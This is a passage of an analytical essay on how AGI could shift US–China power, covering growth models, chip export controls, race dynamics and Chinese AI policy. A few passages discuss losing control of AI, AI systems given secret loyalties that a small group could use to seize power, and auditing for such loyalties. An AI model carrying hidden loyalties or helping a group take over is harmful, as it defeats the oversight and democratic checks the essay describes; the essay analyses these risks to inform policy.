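Sytsma then took the runs that had ended in a 100-fold gap and let the follower adopt one of two policies once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's advanced chips and supply chains, which slows its research and worsens its hardware shortages. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. Sytsma tested each policy at three strengths, and the table gives the percentage of runs in which it prevented the 100-fold gap within 20 years.

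| Policy | Self-improving AI? | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Yes | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Full-stack denial | No | 30.1 | 67.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Yes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | No | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.3 |

Against self-improving AI, even strong denial delayed the 100-fold gap by only 1.3 years on average when it failed to prevent the gap. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial prevented about a quarter of these gaps if the follower imposed it early enough. The results were poor partly because the measures were modest. Medium denial raises *a* by only 0.04, which can't stop AI from improving itself if *a* starts at −0.3.

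Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength. This fits the runs with self-improving AI but seems overstated for the runs without it. In those, strong denial succeeded 93 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for weak denial with the same start time, and strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early start times. Those percentages come from only about 80 runs.

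In these experiments the weaker side restricts the stronger one. As long as the United States is ahead, American limits on chip sales to China do the reverse, so the success rates don't apply to them directly.

### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labor. Without this assumption, a country with millions of AI workers might still be short of nurses or electricians, and each additional AI worker would add less to its output. An appendix to the report covers imperfect substitution. In that case, feedback through deployment is weaker while humans still do much of the work, but it strengthens as AI takes over, so a decisive economic advantage remains possible.

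The model also leaves out misuse, alignment failures and loss of control. It covers economic growth, the first of Stokes's five mechanisms, but assumes that the fourth never happens. This omission is serious for anyone deciding how fast to move, because a leader in the model could rush to deploy AI and get all the benefits without any risk of accidents.

Some of the model's simplifications make permanent divergence look more likely than it probably is. The model assumes that the two economies don't trade goods and that the follower can't form alliances. It also keeps the decay rates constant, although a larger gap might give the follower more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would level off at a very large size.

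The income gap is also measured per person, and national power depends at least partly on totals. A leader with a quarter of the follower's population would need four times the follower's income per person to match its total output. In many of the runs in which the lead kept growing, the leader would still be far short of that after 20 years.

### Diffusion and the fast follower

General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, have uses across the whole economy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that their effect on the rise of great powers depends more on how widely a country adopts them than on who invents them first. On this view, a country could build the first AGI and still fall behind one that used a slightly worse system in every factory, hospital and government office.

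The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* similarly argues that, between the United States and China, the economic advantage goes to whoever first spreads AI across industries, and that no single threshold confers a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. As evidence that China may be moving faster, it cites 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and China's 54 percent share of the world's industrial robot installations. Stokes finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's agenda but isn't the guiding goal for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley. Ruby Scanlon, a CNAS researcher quoted in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), describes the Chinese government as "really pushing this diffusion agenda".

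The robot figures are relevant because a country with automated factories can use better AI in them. The download figures are weaker evidence, because anyone can run a model that its developer has released, and a company in Brazil or Ohio that downloads Qwen may gain more from it than China does. Neither set of figures measures productivity, which is what the argument is about.

"Diffusion" can mean the spread of technology from the leader to the follower, which shrinks the lead, or its spread through the leader's own economy, which increases the lead. People who say that diffusion will prevent dominance usually mean the first, while Ding and The Cipher Brief are mainly concerned with the second. Their view is compatible with lasting dominance, though by the country that is best at using AI.

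Sytsma's equations support this. In them, the feedback favors the country with the larger combined lead, even if someone else invented the technology. The simulations don't test this, because their leader starts ahead in technology, deployment and hardware at once. Suppose instead that one country has technology 1.2 times as good as its rival's, but the rival gets 1.5 times as much labor from deployed AI. With fast capital, the country with better technology has 80 percent of its rival's income. At the flywheel values and with plentiful hardware, that ratio is squared every year, so after three years the country with better technology has about a sixth of its rival's income.

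A country that is behind can also hope to copy the leader. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) explains that a new AI capability usually gets cheaper to copy once someone has demonstrated it, because chips improve, developers find more efficient algorithms and know-how spreads. A fast follower can let the leader pay for the failed experiments and then build what worked.

The simulations may underrate copying as a strategy. The highest value Sytsma allows for a, 0.3, means copying halves the technology gap in a little over two years. If a follower could halve it in six months, a would be about 1.4. At the flywheel values, that still wouldn't be enough while hardware was plentiful, since a × b would be 0.28 against 0.81 for the feedbacks. But once the leader couldn't buy chips as quickly as it wanted, the comparison would be 0.14 against 0.09, and the lead would start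 to fade.

In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma answers the fast-follower argument with the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for building capable models efficiently. Efficiency gains can close a gap in capability without closing the gap in deployment, and they "certainly do not close infrastructure gaps". A country that can build an excellent model but can run only a thousandth as many copies as its rival is still far behind. This seems right, and it means the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which gets most of the attention, is a poor guide to whether a lead will last.

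### Decisive strategic advantage

Some people expect a much more dramatic result than a growing income gap. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, claims that superintelligence will give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world is at stake. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme version of such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a lead in technology and other respects that is large enough for its holder to "achieve complete world domination".

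Sytsma's concept, a decisive economic advantage, is much weaker than a decisive strategic advantage. It describes the direction in which two economies are moving, and it can begin when the leader is only slightly ahead. It doesn't imply that the leader can force anyone to do anything. A decisive strategic advantage is about what the leader could do to everyone else at a given moment, and it doesn't require a rich economy. A country that used AI to disable every other country's nuclear weapons might have one even if its output had barely grown.

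Economic growth could conceivably turn a lead in AI into a lasting lead in power. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing until the rest of the world was small in comparison, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms. One of its arguments is that growth after AGI might be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would keep rising. If two countries follow the same growth path a year apart and both grow by 3 percent a year, the leader's economy is 3 percent larger. If growth speeds up until economies double every year, the leader's economy is twice as large, although the follower is still one year behind.

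This argument is harder to apply to the whole world than to a single rival. The leader would have to outgrow everyone at once, including countries that bought its AI or copied it. Even a huge economic lead might not be enough to dominate other countries. The American economy is already hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, yet North Korea's nuclear weapons still help deter an attack. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader would also have to turn its wealth into a way to defeat such weapons or make their owners too dependent to resist.

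Forethought sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene militarily to stop one country from pulling ahead. That may be the most important limit on its argument, because rivals could see the growth coming. If leaders of a country falling behind accepted Sytsma's finding that late intervention rarely works against self-improving AI, they would have reason to act while the gap was still small and the evidence uncertain. In the Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario, China follows this kind of reasoning and takes drastic action because it fears falling behind for good.

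## The United States gains power

In this end state, AGI particularly benefits the United States, and American power rises relative to the rest of the world. Pavel and colleagues describe two versions. In one, many countries build AGI and the democracies make better use of it. In the other, a single American program gets far ahead of all others.

### A coalition or a single program

In the Multilateral Coalition of Democracies scenario, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. China and Russia struggle to take full advantage of it because the United States and its allies restrict their access to chips, data and other inputs. American companies, universities and defense organizations adopt AGI quickly, and European and American regulators agree on a common approach. Pavel and colleagues compare this to the internet, which the United States developed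 and spread first among its allies. The internet gave the United States a leading position even though it eventually reached everyone.

In the New '90s scenario, American companies build AGI in close partnership with the US government, which directly controls its development. Other countries are more than a year behind in building comparable systems and several years behind in using them. The name refers to the decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no serious rival.

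| | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies | The New '90s |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defense | AGI favors neither | AGI favors attack |
| Dependence on allies | High, because allies supply parts of the chip industry and buy American AI | Low |
| Access to AGI | Wide within the United States and allied countries | Washington decides who gets it |

If AGI finds software flaws faster than anyone can fix them, every new user is a potential attacker, and the government has good reason to limit access. If defenders can keep up, wide access makes a country safer because hospitals and power companies can use AGI to protect themselves.

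This balance may depend partly on who gets access first. In April 2026, the American AI company Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. According to Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. The same skill would have helped attackers if they had received the model first.

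In The New '90s, the government decides not to spread AGI widely, but companies "small and large" develop and deploy it, and the economy grows enormously. That decision is hard to reconcile with so much growth, which would presumably require millions of people to use AGI, any of whom might leak or misuse it. The government could perhaps give most companies a weaker version, but Pavel and colleagues don't discuss this.

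Both versions rely on five premises:

1. The United States keeps its lead in AI.
2. It can deny its rivals the chips they need.
3. American companies and government agencies adopt AI quickly.
4. The AI systems are aligned.
5. American society absorbs the disruption.

### Keeping the lead

Anthropic puts the best American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it calls such estimates uncertain. The American lead in computing power is much larger. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much as China and that the gap is growing.

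The main threat to this lead is copying. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that better American algorithms might soon give the same advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thought security at American AI companies was so poor that China could steal these algorithms. Chinese companies can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic accuses them of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models.

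Anthropic replies that copying can't replace computing power. Researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, so a company with more chips can improve its algorithms faster. This is a good reply if the follower copies only finished models, but it is less convincing if the follower steals the weights of an AI that can do research itself. Aschenbrenner thinks China could then race to superintelligence on its own, perhaps faster than the United States if it took fewer precautions. China would still need chips to run the stolen system, so the first premise depends heavily on the second.

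### The record of chip controls

The best-known advocates of American leadership disagree about how much chips matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls chips and chipmaking tools "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI", according to Euronews (2026). Aschenbrenner expected the hardest constraint on the largest projects to be electricity and construction, where China is strong. China had added roughly as much generating capacity in the previous decade as the United States had in total. He also estimated that China's own AI chips cost only two or three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, which a determined government could afford, but he left open how many China could make.

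China's main problem now seems to be making enough AI chips. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it struggles to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Chinese AI companies and campaigns for tighter controls. However, it also quotes Chinese executives who complain of a shortage.

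American policy has been less consistent than the argument requires. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing each application for a license to export such chips, instead of presuming that it would refuse. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, and eligible chips passing through the country on their way to China faced a 25 percent tariff.

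Few of the chips reached the Chinese mainland. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that Washington had licensed more buyers but that deliveries were still negligible. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The United States had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

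By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of that allowance. Another 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in China sales of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, for the quarter ending October 25. On November 17, it announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

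For much of 2026, Beijing kept more H200s out of China than Washington did. This weakens the common objection that export controls push China to make its own chips. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. But when American chips became legal to buy, Beijing restricted imports and urged companies to use domestic ones. Anthropic adds that China's largest chip programs began years before the controls. The controls may still have made Beijing more determined to develop its own chips, but selling it American ones did not persuade it to stop.

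China also gets around the controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, about as much as Nvidia's legal Hopper sales there in its last reported quarter. A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed the company to sell to China.

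Renting chips abroad may have been more important than smuggling. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models in Southeast Asian data centers, which American law allowed because it restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this, and Tencent's president said it "sets everyone back in China". The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule might cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Some of the lost revenue might come from customers with no link to China, but the total is several times what Nvidia would earn from a year of Hopper sales to China at the latest rate.

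The controls have therefore left China short of computing power, but its models are not far behind. That might be enough for the Multilateral Coalition, in which China has AGI but can't use it as widely as the democracies. It is not enough for the New '90s, in which China is more than a year behind. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes, but this forecast depends on effective enforcement.

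The controls also depend on allies. The companies that make the most advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. If a few of these governments dropped the controls, China could buy much of what it lacks. A self-reliant American program, as in the New '90s, would first have to bring most of this industry to the United States.

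### Adoption, alignment and disruption

The objection to the third premise is Ding's point that wide adoption can matter more than having the best technology. Anthropic accepts this and says China could make up for weaker models by putting AI to work faster and selling it cheaply abroad. A chip shortage would limit China's most demanding uses of AI but would matter less for small models that run a factory line or sort documents. Restricting access also slows adoption in the New '90s.

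Pavel and colleagues give a financial reason for rapid adoption. Private companies fund most American AI development and expect a return. If AGI turned out to be unprofitable, the government would have to spend far more to keep the lead.

The fourth premise is that developers can align AGI, which Pavel and colleagues call a significant and still debated assumption. The objection is that competition encourages developers to take shortcuts. Aschenbrenner replies that a large lead allows time for safety, since a country two years ahead could slow down for six months at a critical moment and a country two months ahead could not. Anthropic estimates the current American lead at at least several months, so a six-month delay might use up all of it.

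The fifth premise is the least defended. In the Multilateral Coalition, AGI causes short-term disruption, which the United States turns to its advantage through innovation and flexible regulation. In the New '90s, policymakers prevent serious unrest with policies that Pavel and colleagues don't describe. Anthropic lists political resilience as one of four fronts in the competition with China but then sets it aside. One objection to the premise is that rapid adoption, which the third premise requires, would also eliminate jobs rapidly. A much richer country could afford to compensate the people who lose work, but only if its government managed to tax the gains and agreed on how to distribute them while the changes were still happening.

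### The case for seeking American primacy

Aschenbrenner's main argument is military. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition defeated an Iraqi army of similar size in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a two-year lead in AI would be worth at least 20 years of ordinary progress, about the same as the coalition's lead. He thinks such a lead could even let the leading country find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

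The comparison depends on factories and armies keeping pace with the inventions. American forces in 1991 had spent years building their stealth aircraft and guided bombs and learning to use them. The United States also had superior technology in Afghanistan, but it withdrew after 20 years without winning. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest for a war that only requires destroying the other side's forces, and weaker for getting another country to do what Washington wants.

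Amodei argues that an American lead would make AI development safer. He told ChinaTalk that he still worries about a race, but that if the United States and China were evenly matched at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead, and almost nothing would stop them. He thinks chip controls would prevent this by holding China back. When DeepSeek came close to American performance at lower cost, he argued that its success made the controls more important.

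Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could achieve the same result. If a few months' lead could be decisive, either side could win by breaking the agreement in secret, and both would know it. He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. He proposes that the United States build a clear lead first. Once its victory is certain, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. In return, China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

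### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing to ASI are also reasons not to race. They assume, as advocates of a race must, that ASI would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this and care most about their own survival. They don't argue that either assumption is true.

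If both are true, a country falling behind has reason to attack before its rival finishes. The leader is also more likely to lose control of its AI, because a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability, which leaves little time to learn how to control it. If the leader keeps control, whoever runs the project gains as much power over fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

Better security doesn't solve the problem. If China can steal American research, it will keep up, and the United States will have paid for a lead it doesn't have. If China can't steal the research, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see three conditions under which the United States could escape this dilemma, and they reject each of them:

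- China might not realize how important ASI is, but then the United States would have no need to race.
- The United States might hide its progress, but enormous data centers are hard to hide.
- China might believe that it could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

They may underestimate how reluctant governments are to start wars. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. China also seems to have responded to American chip restrictions so far by copying and smuggling rather than by going to war. But if ASI could disable China's nuclear weapons, the danger to China would be greater than anything the United States faced in the 1940s. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) builds on this work and argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan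 more likely to turn into war.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table appears to list these last two payoffs in the wrong order, since otherwise a country would do better to hold back whatever its rival did.)

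Suppose one country thinks the other will hold back with probability p. Its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an agreement could work even if inspectors sometimes missed violations.

The result depends on a country's payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, holding back would be better only if the other country were more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If it were more than 10, racing would always be better, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the payoff is small because of the dangers that come with it. Aschenbrenner thinks it is very large, at least for a democracy with a comfortable lead. A good estimate of the payoff would do more to settle their disagreement than better inspections would.

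Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government rationally chooses to race. If the United States builds ASI, it thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control. If it doesn't, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI, which the United States considers equally bad. Racing is therefore safer. But if an agreement could reduce the chance of a Chinese ASI to 5 percent, holding back would be safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

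One reply to *The Manhattan Trap* is that inspectors might not be able to recognize an ASI project. Katzke and Futerman think the size of its data centers would distinguish it from civilian AI. That seems less certain now that companies use very large data centers to train and run commercial models. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that recognizing a project would also become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use far less computing power.

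Another reply, which Katzke and Futerman accept, is that the United States can seek an advantage without racing to ASI. If AI improves gradually and spreads through many economies, they expect other countries to keep up militarily, so nobody has a strong reason to attack. Their argument therefore applies much more to the New '90s than to the Multilateral Coalition. But Beijing might struggle to tell which of the two Washington is pursuing, since both involve chip controls and enormous data centers. American rhetoric could make this worse. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei has written of using AI for "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991".

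Their argument also exposes a weakness in Aschenbrenner's proposed deal. He would have the United States make the offer once its victory was certain, partly to avoid a last-ditch Chinese attack. But China would see defeat coming before then, and he acknowledges that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous". China would also have little reason to trust a promise of noninterference from a country that could soon break it without consequences. An earlier offer would be more credible, but the United States would have less leverage.

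### If a small group captures AGI

Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with perfectly obedient machines and never have to fear a coup or a popular revolt. An American president, a general or the head of an AI company could use the same machines. Human soldiers can refuse illegal orders, and Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would similarly need principles that override its operators' instructions. They argue that a rushed and secret project is unlikely to get those principles right.

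A 2025 Forethought paper on AI-enabled coups describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. Political or military leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that the armed forces later adopt. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain power step by step.

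Such a takeover could still count as an American gain in Pavel and colleagues' scheme, which classifies outcomes by whether the United States has become more powerful as a geopolitical actor. An American dictator with the world's only AGI might have more influence abroad than any elected president. The definition of the end state allows for this, although the New '90s scenario seems to exclude it, because AGI does not undermine the state's legitimacy there.

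Whether the United States would keep its new power after a coup probably depends on how it gained that power. In the Multilateral Coalition, American strength relies on allied chipmakers and markets, and European and Asian democracies might stop cooperating with a government that had seized power. In the New '90s, Washington needs its allies much less, so a dictator could inherit nearly all of America's advantage. In either case, a long struggle for control of the AI systems could weaken the country.

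Aschenbrenner and Amodei want the United States to lead because it is a democracy, so a successful coup would defeat their purpose. Amodei's January 2026 essay names competitive democracies and AI companies among those who might misuse AI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he argues that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

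The precautions against a coup conflict with some of the precautions against China. Forethought recommends sharing the most capable systems among several institutions, auditing them for hidden loyalties and buying AI for critical government functions from more than one supplier. But each additional institution gives foreign spies another target. A single secret program, as in the New '90s, might be easier to protect from theft, but fewer people could notice if its leaders turned it against their own country.

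## An adversary of the United States gains power

In this end state, AGI makes one or more adversaries of the United States relatively more powerful. Pavel and colleagues describe two versions, both with China as the adversary. In Cold War 2, China catches up with the United States, and in Authoritarian Advantage, it becomes the stronger influence on much of the world.

### Cold War 2

The United States and China each try to deny the other AI research and resources. Both fail and end up with roughly equivalent AGI. Most other countries can't afford to build it. Each side tries to lock the rest of the world into using its systems. Both also deploy AI-controlled drones, ships and submarines, which raise the risk of an accidental war over Taiwan or the South China Sea.

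Neither country is defeated in this outcome, which counts as a Chinese gain only because the United States began ahead. In the invented units used earlier, the United States might go from 30 to 50 and China from 20 to 50. The United States would have more power than ever, but no advantage over China. If the starting values were reversed, the same result would count as an American gain.

An analyst therefore has to decide who is ahead before AGI, and the answer depends on the measure. The American economy is larger at market exchange rates, but China's is larger after adjusting for price differences. Pavel and colleagues are unclear about who starts ahead. They write that the United States maintains rough parity "throughout this time", which suggests that the two countries were equal all along, but they also write that AI has had a leveling effect. The scenario is a gain for an adversary only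 if AI had that effect.

Parity would hurt the United States most where it has relied on being stronger, such as around Taiwan, which is about 100 miles from the Chinese coast and thousands of miles from the American mainland. If the two countries had equal forces, China could concentrate its forces near Taiwan while the United States spread its own around the world. Parity might be tolerable elsewhere. The Soviet Union reached rough nuclear parity around 1970, and the United States still came out of the Cold War ahead because it had a better economy and richer allies.

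It's also unclear how long two countries with AGI would stay equal. In Sytsma's model, strong feedback turns even a small lead into a large one, so parity could last only if leads tended to shrink. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* gives a reason to expect this, because whoever makes a breakthrough may be unable to keep it to themselves, and Chinese developers usually trail American ones by only months. But this evidence is only about models, and China would also need enough chips to run them on a comparable scale.

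### Authoritarian Advantage

In this scenario, China uses AI-controlled robots to replace low-skilled workers and AI surveillance to control dissent. It then offers surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power to governments in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. Meanwhile, the United States struggles with disinformation, unemployment and unrest. It tries to end its dependence on Chinese factories by protecting its own, but this slows growth and strains relations with allies that trade heavily with China.

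China doesn't need the best AI for any of this. Pavel and colleagues describe it as leading in commercializing AI and spreading it through society, but they never say it builds AGI first. The scenario therefore seems out of place in the row of the grid where one actor leads AGI development. A China that was six months behind in models but years ahead in using them would also fit the description.

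Either half of the scenario could also happen without the other. If disorder at home cut the power that the United States could use abroad from 30 units to 20, its advantage would disappear even if China gained nothing.

The hardest part of this scenario to believe is that automation throws American society into disorder but leaves Chinese society calm. Pavel and colleagues assume that central control lets authoritarian governments manage the disruption. But China has hundreds of millions of workers whom machines might replace, and its government is worried about them. CNAS cites reporting from 2026 that China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs. China's shrinking workforce will help, since robots can fill jobs that would otherwise stay vacant, but workers who lose factory jobs to automation in their forties will still be out of work.

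Some AI exports would give China more influence than others. A government that buys a surveillance network or a data center from a Chinese company depends on that company for repairs and updates, and Beijing could exploit that dependence. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, creates much less dependence because the user can keep running it without the developer's permission.

### Planning, repression and honest advice

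The scenario relies on the idea that AGI would cure three old weaknesses of authoritarian government: bad economic planning, expensive repression and dishonest advice.

Planning seems the least convincing of these. Soviet planning did not outperform markets, though many people in the West feared during the Cold War that it would. This was partly because, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945, the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people and no central office can collect it. AGI could process far more information than Soviet planners could, but much of that information would still come from managers who gain by exaggerating their output. Companies in market economies would have AGI too, so it would favor China only if it helped planners more than it helped companies. Pavel and colleagues mention Chinese experiments with AI in urban planning. These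 are a sign that officials want such tools, but a city that ran better because of them would be much stronger evidence that AI improves planning.

The case that AI makes repression easier is stronger. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new software, including for commercial customers.

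Pavel and colleagues go further and imagine governments identifying dissidents with nearly perfect accuracy. Suppose 140,000 of China's 1.4 billion people, or one in 10,000, are organizing against the government. A system that judged 99 percent of people correctly would flag almost all of them, along with about 14 million people who had done nothing. Only about 1 in 100 of those flagged would be an organizer. Even at 99.99 percent accuracy, half of the people flagged would be innocent. A government might not mind, because the fear of a mistaken arrest also keeps people quiet, and AGI could investigate 14 million people far more cheaply than human police could. But this would be mass repression, and it would cause resentment.

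Repression also keeps a government in office without necessarily making the country stronger. North Korea controls its people very effectively, and it's poor.

Honest advice matters more for national power. Rulers who punish people for bringing bad news stop hearing it, a problem that Pavel and colleagues call the dictator's dilemma. They suggest that AGI could solve this problem because it would be inherently loyal and "presumably truthful", but their argument depends heavily on the assumption that it would be truthful.

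*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could make the problem worse. Democracies have elections, a free press and open argument to expose a government's mistakes. In a regime without these checks, an AI trained on official records may repeat the government's errors back to it. For example, if village officials inflate their harvests and provincial officials add up the false figures, an AI trained on the totals will overestimate the grain supply. Its advice will look objective, and few people will dare to contradict it.

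Chinese developers also have to train models that respect political limits. According to The Wire China, American officials worry about Chinese models censoring themselves to satisfy regulators. The leadership could order a private version without these limits, but engineers would have to train it and decide how it should answer when the leader asked whether his policy had failed. They would have the same reasons to be careful as a human adviser.

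Better surveillance can make honest information harder to get, because people who know that an AI reads their messages will write what is safe. AGI would probably help most with facts that leave physical traces. A ruler who wanted the truth could use it to check a province's claimed growth against satellite images and electricity use. It would help much less in learning what officials privately think of a planned invasion.

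### Whether democracies adopt more slowly

Pavel and colleagues add that privacy laws, civil liberties and public consultation could slow the adoption of AGI in democracies. This is plausible for some uses, such as combining everyone's medical and police records. But authoritarian governments also delay new technologies. The Soviet Union restricted photocopiers and was slow to build computer networks, partly because it feared losing control of information. China requires security assessments and official registration for some AI services.

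Slow adoption also conflicts with the scenario's claim that automation worsens American unemployment. If privacy laws and consultation kept AGI out of American workplaces, fewer people would lose their jobs to it. Slow adoption and higher unemployment could still occur together if companies automated quickly while the government lagged, or if American factories lost business to more automated Chinese ones. Either explanation is narrower than the claim that AGI fundamentally favors authoritarian rule.

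### How China approaches AGI

China's official plans are closer to Authoritarian Advantage than to a race for AGI. The clearest example is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. In this directive, China's central government tells provinces and ministries to spread AI through six fields, including industry, public services and governance. It sets a target penetration rate for new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The directive also calls for using AI in "public security early warning" and helping countries in the Global South build their own AI capabilities. According to a commentary in the South China Morning Post, it does not go as far as pursuing AGI.

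The Five-Year Plan that China adopted in March 2026 went slightly further and called for exploring pathways toward AGI. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the term had not appeared in a major national policy document since a brief mention in 2023. The Chinese phrase can also mean "general artificial intelligence", without the connotations of the English term. Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks this ambiguity is now a weaker excuse for dismissing the phrase, because the plan distinguishes AGI from general-purpose large models. But the phrase doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary, and Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

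In the CNAS report, Stokes uses four lenses, or ways of interpreting events in China, to ask whether the country is pursuing AGI. He concludes that its approach is a messy and still-developing mix of all four. Other specialists disagree about what matters most in that mix:

- Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want a powerful general-purpose technology and that AGI is not their goal.
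- Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* takes the opposite view. It treats frontier research and wide adoption as two inseparable pillars of one policy.
- Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and finds most of the ambition among scientists and companies, who present their research in the language of official policy.

American companies hope to reach AGI by automating AI research, so that each model helps build a better one. Many of these Chinese scientists expect a route that relies more on what they call embodied AI. In Qian's version, which comes from Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese developer Z.ai, a model predicts what will happen in the physical world, acts through a robot, observes the result and learns from it. This approach suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips, though robots learn slowly because they have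 to wait for the result of each action.

Chinese companies are automating research as well. Qian reports that MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code, and that a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai claimed its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The laboratory called its method a "self-evolving closed loop", but Qian notes that neither used "recursive self-improvement", the term common in Silicon Valley. American analysts who wait for Beijing to announce a race to AGI could therefore miss one that is already happening.

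### The gap between American and Chinese models

As of March 10, 2026, Chinese developers had made 7 of the 28 AI models ranked most capable by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, according to Caixin Global. Only American developers had made more, but the count doesn't show how far the best Chinese model trails the best American one.

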